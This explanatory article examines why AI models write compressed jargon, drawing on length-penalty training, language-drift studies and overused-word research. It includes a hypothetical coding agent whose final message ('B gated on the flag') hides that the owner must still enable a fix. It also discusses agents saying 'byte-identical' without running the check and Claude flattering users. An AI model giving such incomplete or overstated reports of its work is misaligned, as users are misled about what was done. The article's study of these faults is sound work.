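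In early tests, the penalty could slow training at the start, so the team first trained without it and switched it on later. To make a version with shorter reasoning, the team then added a training phase with the same penalty and a much lower maximum length. It also tried training the model on the shortest correct response out of eight, which favours brevity without a penalty in the reward.

Length penalties were common by 2025, when the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* called them a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. The penalties differ in when they apply and how strong they are. Mistral's applies only when a response gets close to the maximum length, so there is no extra reward for making a short answer shorter. Others penalize long responses less, to leave room for hard problems, or stop applying when accuracy falls.

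Most of these methods target the reasoning, but a penalty can also change the answers that users read. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), when a model was trained without a penalty, its answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The answers were shorter with a penalty.

A model can also shorten its responses so much that it solves fewer problems. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a penalty of 0.005 per token cut a small Llama model's average response to grade-school maths problems from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. If a correct answer scores 1, the shortened model would still get a higher average reward per problem, 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, compared with 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 for the original.

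Developers can keep a reward for brevity from reducing accuracy. *HMPO* (2026) rewards brevity only in correct answers, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) uses a moderate length penalty because a strong one left the model little better than before training. Stronger models can also shorten their reasoning more before they start making mistakes. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), a model with seven billion parameters could still solve grade-school problems after its reasoning was cut by up to 90%. These precautions protect accuracy, but a reward based only on correctness and length still gives no credit for defining a term or including a linking word.

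### A small model and an optional word

Clark and colleagues tested how a length penalty affects grammar. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, to turn descriptions of events into single English sentences. One description lists the event "mail", the sender "he", the recipient "the kids" and the object "a book". The model can write "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids", which is one token longer.

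The training used four such choices, including the one about the book. In two others, the model could keep or drop "that", as in "the book that the professor wrote" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The fourth, between "picked up the book" and "picked the book up", was a control because both versions have the same length.

The reward for each sentence was

reward = correct × format − λ × tokens

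"Correct" is 1 if the sentence uses every phrase of the description word for word and in the right role, and 0 otherwise. "Format" is 1 if the output is a single, properly punctuated sentence with nothing added. A program checks both and accepts either version of the wording. λ (lambda) is the length penalty per token. The model was not instructed to be brief.

At each step of training, the model wrote 16 sentences for each of eight descriptions. The program scored each sentence, then subtracted the average score of its group of 16 to get the sentence's advantage. Training makes sentences with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

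Suppose λ is 0.01 and each of the 16 sentences has ten tokens, but one is wrong. The 15 correct ones score 0.90 and the wrong one −0.10, for an average of 0.8375. The advantages are +0.0625 for each correct sentence and −0.9375 for the wrong one, so the model learns mainly to avoid the mistake.

If all 16 sentences are correct, and eight have ten tokens while the other eight have eleven, they score 0.90 and 0.89. The average is 0.895, so the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005. Only length now affects the advantages, and the small push it creates favors the shorter sentences every time.

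Some versions of this training method also divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread. In the second example, that would turn +0.005 and −0.005 into about +1 and −1. Clark and colleagues left this step out because it would magnify small differences in length. If a developer keeps it, even a very small length penalty may have a strong effect on problems the model has already mastered.

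### How far a penalty should shift the wording

Developers often add a second term, called the KL term, to keep a model from changing too much. It lowers the model's score when its word probabilities move away from those of the original model, and β (beta) sets how large this penalty is. The term is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

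With a KL term, the best possible model gives each sentence a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β). Take a short and a long version that are both correct and differ by Δ tokens. Their rewards differ only by λΔ. Dividing the probability of the short version by that of the long one gives

new odds = old odds × e^(λΔ/β)

The odds of the short version are its share divided by the long version's share. The penalty adds λΔ/β to the logarithm of these odds.

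Suppose the original model uses the short version 30% of the time. The odds are then 30/70, or 0.43. With β = 0.04, a saving of one token and λ = 0.01, the shift is 0.01 × 1 / 0.04 = 0.25. Since e^0.25 is about 1.28, the new odds are 0.55, which is a share of about 35%. Clark and colleagues used these values of λ:

| Length penalty λ | Shift in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | Best share for the short version |
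|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 1.28 | 35% |
| 0.03 | 0.75 | 2.12 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 84% |

The highest penalty, 0.1 per token, is extreme because a correct ten-token sentence scores zero, the same as an empty reply. Even at that penalty, the KL term should preserve some of the longer versions.

Without the KL term (β = 0), there is no such balance. Any penalty above zero keeps favouring the short version for as long as training goes on.

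The formula also assumes that the model is always compared with the original model. The Kimi team instead compared its model with the version from the previous round of training. With a penalty like the one in this experiment, the shifts could then add up. Ten rounds that each add 0.25 would take the short version from 30% to 84%, the same as one round with ten times the penalty.

### What the small model learned

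Clark and colleagues trained the model 24 times, once for each combination of four penalties, two values of β (0 and 0.04) and three random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so using three shows how much the results depend on chance.

Without the KL term, every run with a penalty ended with the model leaving out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time, even at the smallest penalty. With the KL term, the preference for the short version rose more gradually. The model could still do its task, since both versions count as correct.

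People sometimes drop "that", but they are more likely to keep it when the words after it are hard to predict. A model that always drops it does so even in those places, where a reader can use the help.

The researchers also tested six choices that the training hadn't included. The first two in the table involve "that", and the other four are unrelated to the training task.

| Short version | Long version | Tokens saved | Effect of the penalty |
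|---|---|---|---|
| was sure the door was locked | was sure that the door was locked | 1 | More short versions |
| so we could follow along | so that we could follow along | 1 | More short versions |
| the old house's roof | the roof of the old house | 1 | More short versions, but only without the KL term |
| all the cookies | all of the cookies | 1 | Little room to rise, as the original model already preferred the short version |
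| a falling branch hit it | it was hit by a falling branch | Usually 2 | None |
| to catch the train | in order to catch the train | 2 | None |

Clark and colleagues conclude that the model learned a tendency to compress that carries over to new constructions. This is a fair conclusion for the word "that", but the evidence for the other constructions is weak. Only one of the four unrelated choices changed. The two that save the most tokens didn't change at all, though we would expect them to if the model had learned a general habit of saving tokens. The choice that includes "the old house's roof" may have changed because that phrase resembles "mailed the kids a book". Both drop a small word ("of" or "to") and put the owner or recipient first.

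For these six choices, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to two ready-made sentences, rather than counting what it wrote. They also had every trained model answer 40 open-ended prompts, which is closer to ordinary use, and measured how unusual the word sequences in the answers were, but they drew no conclusion from the results.

The runs with neither a penalty nor a KL term are the most useful for the drift account. In those runs, the preference for the short version ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. Both versions earn the same reward, but training makes whatever appears in correct sentences more common. If the correct sentences in an early batch happen to leave out "that" more often than the wrong ones do, the next batch will contain fewer "thats", and later batches can continue the trend.

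So a reward for correctness can by itself eliminate the mixture of forms that a model learned from people, and can push the model toward using "that" either too often or too rarely. If frontier models had drifted at random, some of them should overuse the word, but most of the nine recent models, from four developers, leave it out too often. This suggests a common cause, which might be length penalties or training on each other's output. Clark and colleagues also speculate that dense wording helps a model solve hard problems, which could explain why the models drifted in the same direction.

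### From a missing "that" to an unexplained label

Leaving out "that" is correct English, and often better English. It compresses language far less than "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers" does. The experiment used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 500 training steps and one-sentence answers. The model could shorten very little except the grammar, because every phrase of the description had to appear word for word. A coding agent writing its final message can also cut a finding, skip an explanation or replace a description with a label.

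The formula covers those savings too, provided that the program checking the work ignores them. If a model leaves out a 12-token definition 30% of the time, then with λ = 0.01 and β = 0.04 the shift is 3, the odds of omission rise twentyfold, and the best share of omissions is about 90%. The same penalty gave 35% for a one-token "that". By this calculation, a length penalty puts more pressure on definitions than on grammar. The experiment did not test this, because none of its training tasks let the model drop a definition.

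A direct test would train the same coding agent with and without a length penalty and give both sets of messages to readers. Clark and colleagues say that studying frontier models during their post-training isn't feasible at scale, so they use stand-ins like the Qwen model. Published training recipes don't provide the missing evidence. *Kimi k1.5* describes an older model than the Kimi K2.5 in their first experiment, and it can't show how Anthropic trained Claude.

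Compression doesn't seem to explain some of the language users complain about. For example, "load-bearing" is no shorter than "important", and Claude Opus 5 wrote at great length while using many of the hard-to-read patterns. Olmo Instruct, which was tuned for short answers, also wrote plainer English than Olmo Think, the opposite of what we would expect from a simple version of the compression explanation.

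The Olmo result would make more sense if the dense style forms in the reasoning and then carries over into the answers. Developers apply most of their length penalties to the reasoning, and no reader has to follow it.

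## How an agent's working shorthand reaches the user

Some of the language that users can't follow develops during a session, after training has ended. As the agent works, it adopts a shorthand of labels, abbreviations and fragments that the user never learned. A hypothetical task shows how this shorthand builds up.

The owner of an online shop notices that some customers get two confirmation emails for one order, asks a coding agent to fix this, and goes to lunch. After reading the code, the agent finds two possible causes. Customers may be clicking "Pay" twice, or the payment company may be sending the shop the same payment notice twice. The agent labels these case A and case B and keeps working for another thirty tool calls.

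| Tool call | What the agent writes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | "Case A: customer clicks Pay twice. Case B: payment notice arrives twice." | Nothing important |
| 13 | "Pay button locks after first click → not A" | What A was |
| 19 | "B confirmed" | What B was, and how the agent confirmed it |
| 28 | "Added ignore_repeat_notices, default off" | What the new setting is for |
| 33 | "B behind the flag, tests pass" | The setting's name, that it is off, and that "B" now means the fix and not the bug |
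| Final message | "B gated on the flag." | That the owner still has to do something |

A flag is a setting that is either on or off, and "gated on" means "works only with". The agent has written a fix that ignores repeated notices, but the fix does nothing until someone turns the flag on. The owner could just as easily think the message means that the bug appears only when the flag is on. If so, the owner will leave the flag off, and customers will keep getting two emails.

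Each step saved a few words and did no harm at the time, because the definition from call 6 was still in the context window. The worst loss came at call 33, when the agent shortened "the fix for B" to "B". A glossary wouldn't repair that, because an entry such as "B: payment notice arrives twice" would make the user more likely to think "B" meant the problem instead of its fix.

Experience with agents helps a reader understand only part of the message. In the University of Waterloo interview, Yuntian Deng says that people familiar with the style can understand an agent's compressed output immediately. That is plausible for "gated on", which means the same thing in every project, but the owner can't learn what B is from experience with agents. A usable message would be: "The payment company sometimes reports the same payment twice, and the shop then sends a second email. I've written a fix,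 but it stays off until you turn on the setting ignore_repeat_notices."

### Anthropic's description of the fault

Anthropic's developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* similarly says that in long conversations with many tool calls and a lot of text in the context window, the model can write "dense arrow-chain shorthand", go deep into implementation detail, refer to thinking the user never saw, or use overly technical phrasing.

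In the shop example, an arrow chain might be "dup notice → 2nd order event → 2nd mail". Each arrow could mean "causes", "turns into" or "and then". An implementation detail might be the name of the function that compares two notices, which the owner doesn't need to know to turn on a setting. The remark about unseen thinking is literally true, since Fable 5 shows at most a summary of its private reasoning.

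Anthropic doesn't object to shorthand between tool calls, which it compares to thinking out loud, but its guide includes instructions meant to keep that shorthand out of the final message. The guide also warns that a hard request can take many minutes and an unsupervised run several hours. In that time, the agent can accumulate many labels, and users can forget the details of what they asked.

This is better evidence than a forum thread, because Anthropic can test its model on far more tasks than any one user can, and a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. But the guide gives no figures, so "can produce" could mean that the fault appears in one long run out of five or one out of five hundred.

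### Whether messages get denser during a session

Shorthand that builds up as an agent works explains at most part of the compressed style. If it builds up, a message after forty tool calls should be harder to read than one after two. Robitza's impression, described on slhck.info, matches this: the style appears more often after Claude has done more reasoning or made more tool calls. But he adds that it is "also very common in the first response to a prompt", and labels from earlier in a session can't explain a first response that follows little or no work.

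No published count by turn seems to settle this. Clark and colleagues found smaller effects in single-reply essays than in chats and coding sessions, but they pooled the 1,428 chat replies instead of counting by turn. Turn number may also be the wrong thing to count, because the simulated user in the chats read every reply and could learn each new term as it came up.

The coding sessions are closer to the shop, because the simulated owner saw only what the model wrote in the conversation, and no tool calls, results or code changes. Sorting the final messages from these sessions by the number of tool calls before each one would be a fairer test. Comparing them with the notes the models wrote between tool calls, which the researchers left out of their analysis, would also help.

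### How two people shorten a name

People invent shorthand too. For *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) studied eight pairs of Stanford students. Partners sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract figure made of seven geometric pieces. One student, the director, described the figures in a set order so that the other, the matcher, could arrange the cards the same way. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

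One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". By the fourth round, the director had shortened this to "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, and they went from speaking 3.7 times per figure to about once. The pairs made mistakes on only 2% of the cards.

The agent shortened "payment notice arrives twice" to "B" much as the director shortened names, but without a partner to approve each change. Usually the matcher just said "okay" or let the director go on to the next card. Both took that as a sign that the matcher had understood the name, so it stayed in use. When a name didn't work, the director found out at once. For example, one matcher hesitated at "the rabbit", and the director added that the figure was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down. Matchers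 asked for more detail in 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an older experiment in which people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their repeated descriptions less. The agent in the example shortens its descriptions even though its owner is at lunch and gives it about as little feedback as a tape recorder would. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose a weaker duty for writers and others who can't check with their audience, which is to make sure that the audience should have been able to understand.

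Speakers also go back to longer descriptions when the listener changes. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), the director did six rounds with one partner and then six with another. The second partner had spent the first six rounds in one of four places. Eight groups of three students took part for each place.

| Where the second partner had been | Words per figure, last round with first partner | Words per figure, first round with second partner |
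|---|---|---|
| Beside the director, listening and seeing the figures | 8.8 | 15.4 |
| In another room, following the sound and the figures on video | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| In the same room, listening but unable to see the figures | 9.8 | 45.5 |
| In another room, doing something else | 8.2 | 30.4 |

The directors realized without being told that "the ice skater" might mean nothing to a newcomer, and they used nearly four times as many words for a partner who had missed everything. The agent should expand its final message in the same way, because the owner coming back from lunch has also missed the earlier work.

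The partners in the third row resemble users who watch the tool calls scroll past without opening any files. These partners had heard all the names but didn't know what they stood for, and directors used even more words with them than with complete newcomers, though the difference in time was too small to be reliable. Having seen "B confirmed" go by may therefore not help the owner much.

### Whether language models shorten names the same way

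In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) had five models that can process images play a similar game, with GPT-4 as the listener. None of the models communicated more efficiently over time without being prompted to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions in later rounds and kept using new words for the same picture, which gives the listener more to work out.

The researchers had to tell these three models to shorten their messages each round, reuse words from earlier messages, and keep a message once it couldn't get any shorter before they behaved like people. So training on human conversation, in which people often shorten names, had not been enough to teach the models to do it.

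In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained two small open models to shorten repeated references to the same thing. They collected passages from 2,000 television scripts in which someone refers to a thing at length and later refers to it briefly. They used about 11,000 examples to train the models to prefer the brief wording for the later mention, and another 10,000 to train them to keep the first mention full, because the listener has no shared history to draw on at that point.

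In a game about everyday objects, the trained Gemma model cut its messages from 42 characters to 31 over six rounds, and Llama went from 48 to 42. The listener, GPT-4o mini, picked the right object more often as the messages got shorter. Human speakers cut theirs to 17 characters.

That rule, using the full form first and a short form later, wouldn't help the shop owner. The owner first sees "B" in the final message, but the context window already contains it several times. A model that goes by its context window would treat "B" as already introduced. To avoid this, it has to keep track of which mentions the reader has seen.

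The training reward also affects whether people can understand an agent's shorthand. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports on models trained through simulated games, with a reward for being understood and a penalty for message length. Neither was enough alone, but with both, the models' messages to human partners became up to 41% shorter during a game while the partners' success rose by 15%. A coding agent trained with a length penalty and an automatic test of its code is also pushed to write less, but it is rewarded for working code, whether or not anyone understands its messages.

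These experiments used older models than the ones people complained about in 2026, and in every experiment the speaker learned after each message whether the listener had picked the right object. How a current agent shortens names when it works alone for a few hours is still an open question.

### Does private reasoning carry over into the answer?

Olmo Think, which writes out private reasoning before it answers, used less plain English than Olmo Instruct, which doesn't. Perhaps a model that writes notes no reader has to follow carries the same style into its answers. If so, the same model should write more plainly with its reasoning switched off, and its odd phrases should appear in the reasoning before they appear in the answer. Clark and colleagues ran all nine recent models at a medium reasoning setting, so they didn't test the effect of switching reasoning off.

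There is fairly good evidence that the reasoning itself becomes harder to read. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a mathematical argument for why this can happen. They define language drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's, and prove that it has no upper limit when the reward depends only on the final answer. The drift is limited when a model learns by imitating worked examples, because training keeps pulling its text towards those examples.

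Sullivan and Koller then trained three small base models on grade-school maths problems, using both reward training and learning from examples, five times each. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they showed the beginning of each solution, without the problem, to three other small models and had them guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the guesses were worse with reasoning from reward training than with reasoning learned from examples, even when the two versions were equally accurate. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the drift towards less readable reasoning comes from learning to do something new.

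The researchers also had models from separate training runs interpret each other's reasoning. The reward-trained versions of Llama and Gemma were worse at this than the example-trained versions, so each run had apparently developed its own habits. This finding doesn't fit well with the complaints about Claudish, since models from four developers overuse several of the same patterns.

The readers in these tests were all models, and text that is hard to guess from isn't necessarily written in shorthand. In one of the paper's examples, the model confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it, which is more an arithmetic mistake than a writing problem. Other measurements are no more reliable. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define readability inconsistently and that some use an AI judge instead of human readers. In *Balancing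 Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a model did the scoring. Training for correct answers alone produced the least readable reasoning, but it scored only 2.1 points below the original model, with scores in the nineties.

Sullivan and Koller go further and argue that limiting a model's drift from human language must also limit how well it performs. Their proof doesn't show that readable reasoning reduces accuracy, because their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Since people sometimes get sums wrong, a model that never did would count as having drifted infinitely far from human language, even if it explained each step in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller have yet to test their claim in an experiment. The legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured is better evidence that readability reduces accuracy.

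All of this concerns the private text, and there is much less evidence that its style reaches the user. A Reddit user quoted by mcp.directory thought Claude seemed to be talking to itself. When challenged, Claude agreed that it was, in very dense shorthand. But a model cannot observe its own training, and Claude is known for telling users that they are right. mcp.directory rightly treats the idea that the shorthand carries over as a hypothesis.

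OpenAI's GPT-5 is a counterexample. Sullivan and Koller quote some of its private reasoning, which the evaluation group METR had uncovered, including lines such as "Ear illusions." and "But forging above". Yet the blogger cmart thought GPT-5 wrote more normally than Claude. One blogger's impression is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can reason in gibberish and still answer in ordinary English. Something besides the style of Claude's reasoning must therefore determine how much of it reaches the user.

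### Are models learning to write for other agents?

In August 2026, the journalist Taylor Lorenz relayed a product executive's guess that developers tune their models to write for other agents. This is only a lead, since it comes second-hand from one person, but it is plausible. Anthropic's guide says that Fable 5 hands subtasks to other agents more readily than earlier models, and keeps up long exchanges with them. It also recommends giving the model a place to write notes for later sessions. Other models read a growing share of what such a model writes.

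If models write densely because they were tuned to write for other agents, then agents should understand the dense style well, and a model should write much the same way whether its reader is a person or a program. Ethan Mollick observed that the jargon grew denser as several agents worked together, which fits this explanation. But the jargon could also have grown denser just because the agents had worked for a long time.

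The best evidence on how agents cope with shorthand suggests that it can slow them down. *Beyond Human-Readable* (2026) gave an agent the same software log in several formats and asked it five questions about the log. One version was in ordinary English, with lines such as "Payment failed for order #4521: insufficient funds". Another replaced much of the wording with codes and was 17% shorter. The agent answered all five questions correctly with both versions, but the session with the compressed log took seven minutes instead of just over a minute and a half, and used 67% more tokens. The agent spent much of the extra effort working out undefined codes.

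The test had only five questions and used a log rather than a message. Still, the agent, like the shop owner, struggled to read someone else's abbreviations. A developer who rewarded messages that other agents could use with little computation might well get messages that define more of their terms. Similarly, when Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that would convince a much weaker model, the solutions stayed readable for people.

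Clark and colleagues have unused material that bears on this. At the end of each coding session, they asked the model to write a summary file from which the session could continue later. Such a file is mainly for the next agent. If the files were much denser than the final messages to the owner, the models would evidently be adjusting to their readers, at least a little. Equal density would support the executive's guess, though it could also mean that the models take no account of readers at all.

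### Do agents edit prose as they edit code?

Programmers usually look at a change to a program as a diff, a list of the lines removed and added. The format works because the reviewer has the old version and wants to know what changed. But most readers of a report on why customers get two emails never saw the report's first version and don't care what was wrong with it.

Suppose an agent blames customers for clicking twice in its first report, and the owner points out that the button locks. The second version might open with "The double-click explanation does not hold up," which would confuse anyone who hadn't read the first. On slhck.info, Robitza describes reports organised this way, under "What holds up" and "What was wrong", where the reader sees claims rejected that were never explained. He suspects that reinforcement learning concentrates on code edits, where describing what changed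 is fine, and that the habit spreads to prose.

If he is right, the fault should be common in revised documents and rare in first drafts, and models with more training on code edits should show it more. His examples all come from revisions, but they also all come from one user of one model. Nobody seems to have counted how often the fault occurs or compared models with different amounts of that training.

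A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on training on code, is that the agent is responding to what is in its context window. When it writes the second version, the window contains the first version and the owner's correction, which is the latest request. Reporting the correction is therefore natural, just as "B" was a natural name for the bug. People do this too, for example when they answer a reviewer's comment in the middle of a paper.

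A user can partly separate the two explanations by opening a new session and giving the agent only the corrected facts. If the new report doesn't have the fault, the old version in the context window was necessary for it. Robitza's idea could still be right, because a habit learned from code edits would also show up only when there was an old version to revise.

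## Why the same technical metaphors keep returning

"This test is load-bearing" is short and grammatically simple, but it doesn't tell the reader what depends on the test. Recurring metaphors like this one are therefore a separate problem from stacked nouns and missing "thats", and they probably have different causes.

Repetition makes the jargon more irritating. Clark and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 used an odd phrase, apparently "verified red", four times in one coding session.

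### What three of the words mean to specialists

A load-bearing wall carries the weight of the floors or roof above it, and a builder who hears the term knows not to knock the wall down. The metaphor can be just as useful in software, for example for a line of code that looks pointless but stops customers from paying twice. But according to Jadhav, Claude applies it to functions, paragraphs and, in one second-hand report, fictional characters. If nearly everything is called load-bearing, readers can no longer tell from the word what is unsafe to remove, though they would still understand a literal warning such as "If you delete this line, customers can pay twice."

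Michael Feathers popularized the programming term "seam" in a 2004 book about working with old code. A seam is a place where a programmer can change what a program does without editing the code there. For example, if a shop's order code sends email through whatever mail service the rest of the program supplies, a test can supply a fake one and process an order without emailing anyone. When an agent calls every boundary between two parts of a program a seam, the reader can't tell whether such a swap is possible.

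Two files are byte-identical if they match in every byte, the small unit in which computers store data. Two spreadsheets with the same figures may not be byte-identical because they contain different save dates. The term is useful because it describes a check that a program can run quickly. If an agent uses it after reading two files and noticing no important difference, the user will wrongly believe that the agent ran this check.

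### How common the words are

Jadhav reports that in Claude Code issue 53454, a bug report dated 26 April 2026, one user counted 0.5 uses of "load-bearing" per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in Opus 4.7. In 300-word messages, that is about one use every 67 messages for Opus 4.6 and about one every three for Opus 4.7.

The 24-fold increase depends heavily on the lower rate. In a sample of 20,000 words, a rate of 0.5 per 10,000 is a single use, and a second use would have halved the increase to 12-fold. The user may also have given the two models different work. But even a much smaller jump would be noticeable, and users reported the word again in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

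A much larger count covers a whole style of writing rather than particular metaphors. Louis Abraham sorted the descriptions of pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into eight groups by vocabulary. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) quotes Abraham's finding that one group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026.

Gruber takes this as a sign of how repetitive Claude is. But the descriptions were sorted only by their words, with no record of who or what had written them, and every description had to go into one of the eight groups. Claude's group may also include descriptions by other companies' agents and by people who write like them. The group also grows whenever another programmer lets an agent write the description, even if no agent becomes more repetitive. The count is good evidence that one vocabulary has spread very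 quickly through this kind of text, but it can't confirm the jump between Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

### Do human raters like the overused words?

Before "load-bearing", the best-known overused word was ChatGPT's "delve". Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, of Florida State University, first looked for its source in the models' design, the way they pick each word, and the text they learn from. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), they found no evidence that any of these was the cause and left open whether human feedback was.

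*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested whether human-feedback training contributes to models' overuse of certain words. Two versions of a small Llama model, one from before that training and one from after it, were given the opening halves of 9,853 medical abstracts to continue. The later version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, up from 0.6 in the earlier version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, up from 4.3. Of the 814 words that the later version used significantly more often than the earlier one, 813 were also more frequent in its continuations than in the abstracts' real second halves.

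The later version had also gone through other kinds of training, so the researchers had to test whether raters prefer such words. They had Llama write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from the same keywords. They removed any that were too long or too short, or that contained notorious words such as "delve". Then they scored the rest by how many of the newly favoured words they contained, and selected 30 pairs that differed greatly in score but were nearly the same length.

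The researchers recruited 400 people from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries. Each person saw 20 pairs of abstracts and chose the better one in each pair. After excluding people who had rushed or failed attention checks, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

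Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although only about 210 people gave them. Their second analysis accounts for differences between people and between pairs, but it tests whether the 52.4% differs from zero rather than from 50%, an even split. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 55%, which includes 50%. So any preference among the raters is small, and the experiment doesn't firmly establish that there is one.

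Even a preference that small could have a large effect. In the usual mathematical model of ratings, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.096. With a KL term as strong as in the length-penalty experiment (β = 0.04), training would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 11, so a model that had chosen it half the time would choose it about 92% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would choose it about 72% of the time. These percentages are theoretical limits, and a real reward model may not detect such a small preference at all.

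Raters may also turn against a word once they recognise it. When the high-scoring abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, so it needs another test, but it is consistent with their first study. Florida State University's *Why Does ChatGPT ‘Delve’ So Much?* reports that participants in that study reacted much more negatively to "delve" than to other buzzwords.

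This could be one reason new favourites replace old ones. Raters, or the developer, stop rewarding a phrase once everyone has learned to spot it, while a fresher one still sounds good. "You're absolutely right!" followed a similar pattern. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that it had targeted flattery in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by the new year users were complaining about other words. Jadhav notes that this doesn't prove the release ended the phrase.

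### The same pattern in six model families

Juzek has since repeated the comparison on a larger scale with other colleagues. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, used 42,000 medical abstracts from before ChatGPT and models from six developers. They took passages of about 50 words and recorded whether each word appeared at least once. Their score for a word is

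shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

H, B and I are the shares of passages that contain the word in human text, the base model's text and the Instruct model's text. If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of base passages and 20% of Instruct passages, the Instruct share is 10 points above the human share and 8 points above the base share. The formula takes the smaller increase, 8 points, and subtracts the 2 points by which the base share exceeds the human share, which leaves 6.

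The highest-scoring words included "furthermore", "additionally", "crucial" and "highlight", which scored 5.7 points. If the GitHub user's count is right, "load-bearing" rose by about as much as "highlight" between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. At 12 uses per 10,000 words, it would appear in up to 6% of such passages.

The companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), found larger shifts in the Instruct model than in the base model in all six families. The comparison can't show whether the raters' choices caused the difference, because the Instruct models had also learned from example answers. Claude couldn't be included because the method needs a base model that researchers can download.

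The later training also tended to favour words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance", which Ming and colleagues tentatively call a language of prestige. "Load-bearing", "seam" and "gate" don't fit that description, since all three have Germanic roots. If raters reward them, it is presumably because they sound like the words of an experienced engineer. This would be easy to test by showing programmers pairs of agent messages that differ only in whether something "is load-bearing" or "would break the login page if removed".

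### A phrase that sounds good once

The best recent evidence on what graders reward comes from counts of the phrase "rather than". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found that its frequency in research papers on language technology rose from 0.13 uses per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Papers that GPT-6 Sol wrote from the titles and abstracts of real ones had about two uses per 1,000 words, and the newer Claude models also used the phrase in nearly every paper.

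The researchers looked at four public collections of paired answers in which a rater had marked the better one. People rated two of the collections and AI models rated the other two. The researchers also gave four open reward models the same sentence with its "rather than" clause, without it, and, as a control, with a clause of the same length that made no contrast. They conclude that raters and reward models both favour the "rather than" construction.

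Their explanation is that a grader sees one answer at a time. A contrast can make a single answer look careful, so it earns credit, but the grader never sees how often contrasts recur in a long text. The same reasoning would apply to "load-bearing". A rater who sees it once may find it vivid and exact, while a user who works with the agent all day sees it repeatedly. This is a conjecture, but unlike a general liking for fancy words, it explains how people can reward a phrase in training and hate it in use.

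Zamaraeva and colleagues also found evidence against this when they tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published its versions from each stage of post-training. "Rather than" was no more common after training on preferences, or after training on checkable answers, than before either stage. Training on preferences evidently doesn't have to produce the habit, though Tülu 3 is a small model from 2024 and wrote short papers, so it may not be a good guide to the commercial models of 2026.

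### Models that learn from other models

A model trained on text from an older one can pick up the words the older model overuses. Graders may then reinforce this overuse, so the next model starts with more of it. Juzek and colleagues cite earlier work that warns of such feedback loops, but they didn't test for one.

The loop is plausible for Claude's vocabulary, because public code is a common source of training text. If Abraham's count is roughly right, nearly half of the descriptions will be in one style when a model is trained on pull requests written in 2026. The same process could spread words from one company's models to another's, as the blogger cmart suspected had happened with Kimi K3.

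Tülu 3 doesn't rule this out. It belongs to the same generation as GPT-4o, which used "rather than" no more often than human writers did in 2019, so a model that learned from its contemporaries would have picked up little of the habit. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with text from Claude and one without, and count how often each uses "load-bearing". Until someone publishes such a test, inheritance is a reasonable guess about how the words spread, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 used one of them so much more than Opus 4.6.

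### Prompts and watermarks

A model may also pick up words from its instructions. In June 2026, Claude Code's instructions for Fable 5 included a passage containing "load-bearing", which may have strengthened that model's use of the word. The passage can't have started the habit, because the bug report dates from April and concerns Opus 4.7. Users also complained about the word in Opus 4.8, whose instructions lacked the passage. The passage's writer may even have picked up the word from Claude.

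Models can overuse a phrase that never appears in their instructions. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave the models prompts without "rather than" or any similar contrast, but GPT-6 Sol still used it in all 400 of its papers.

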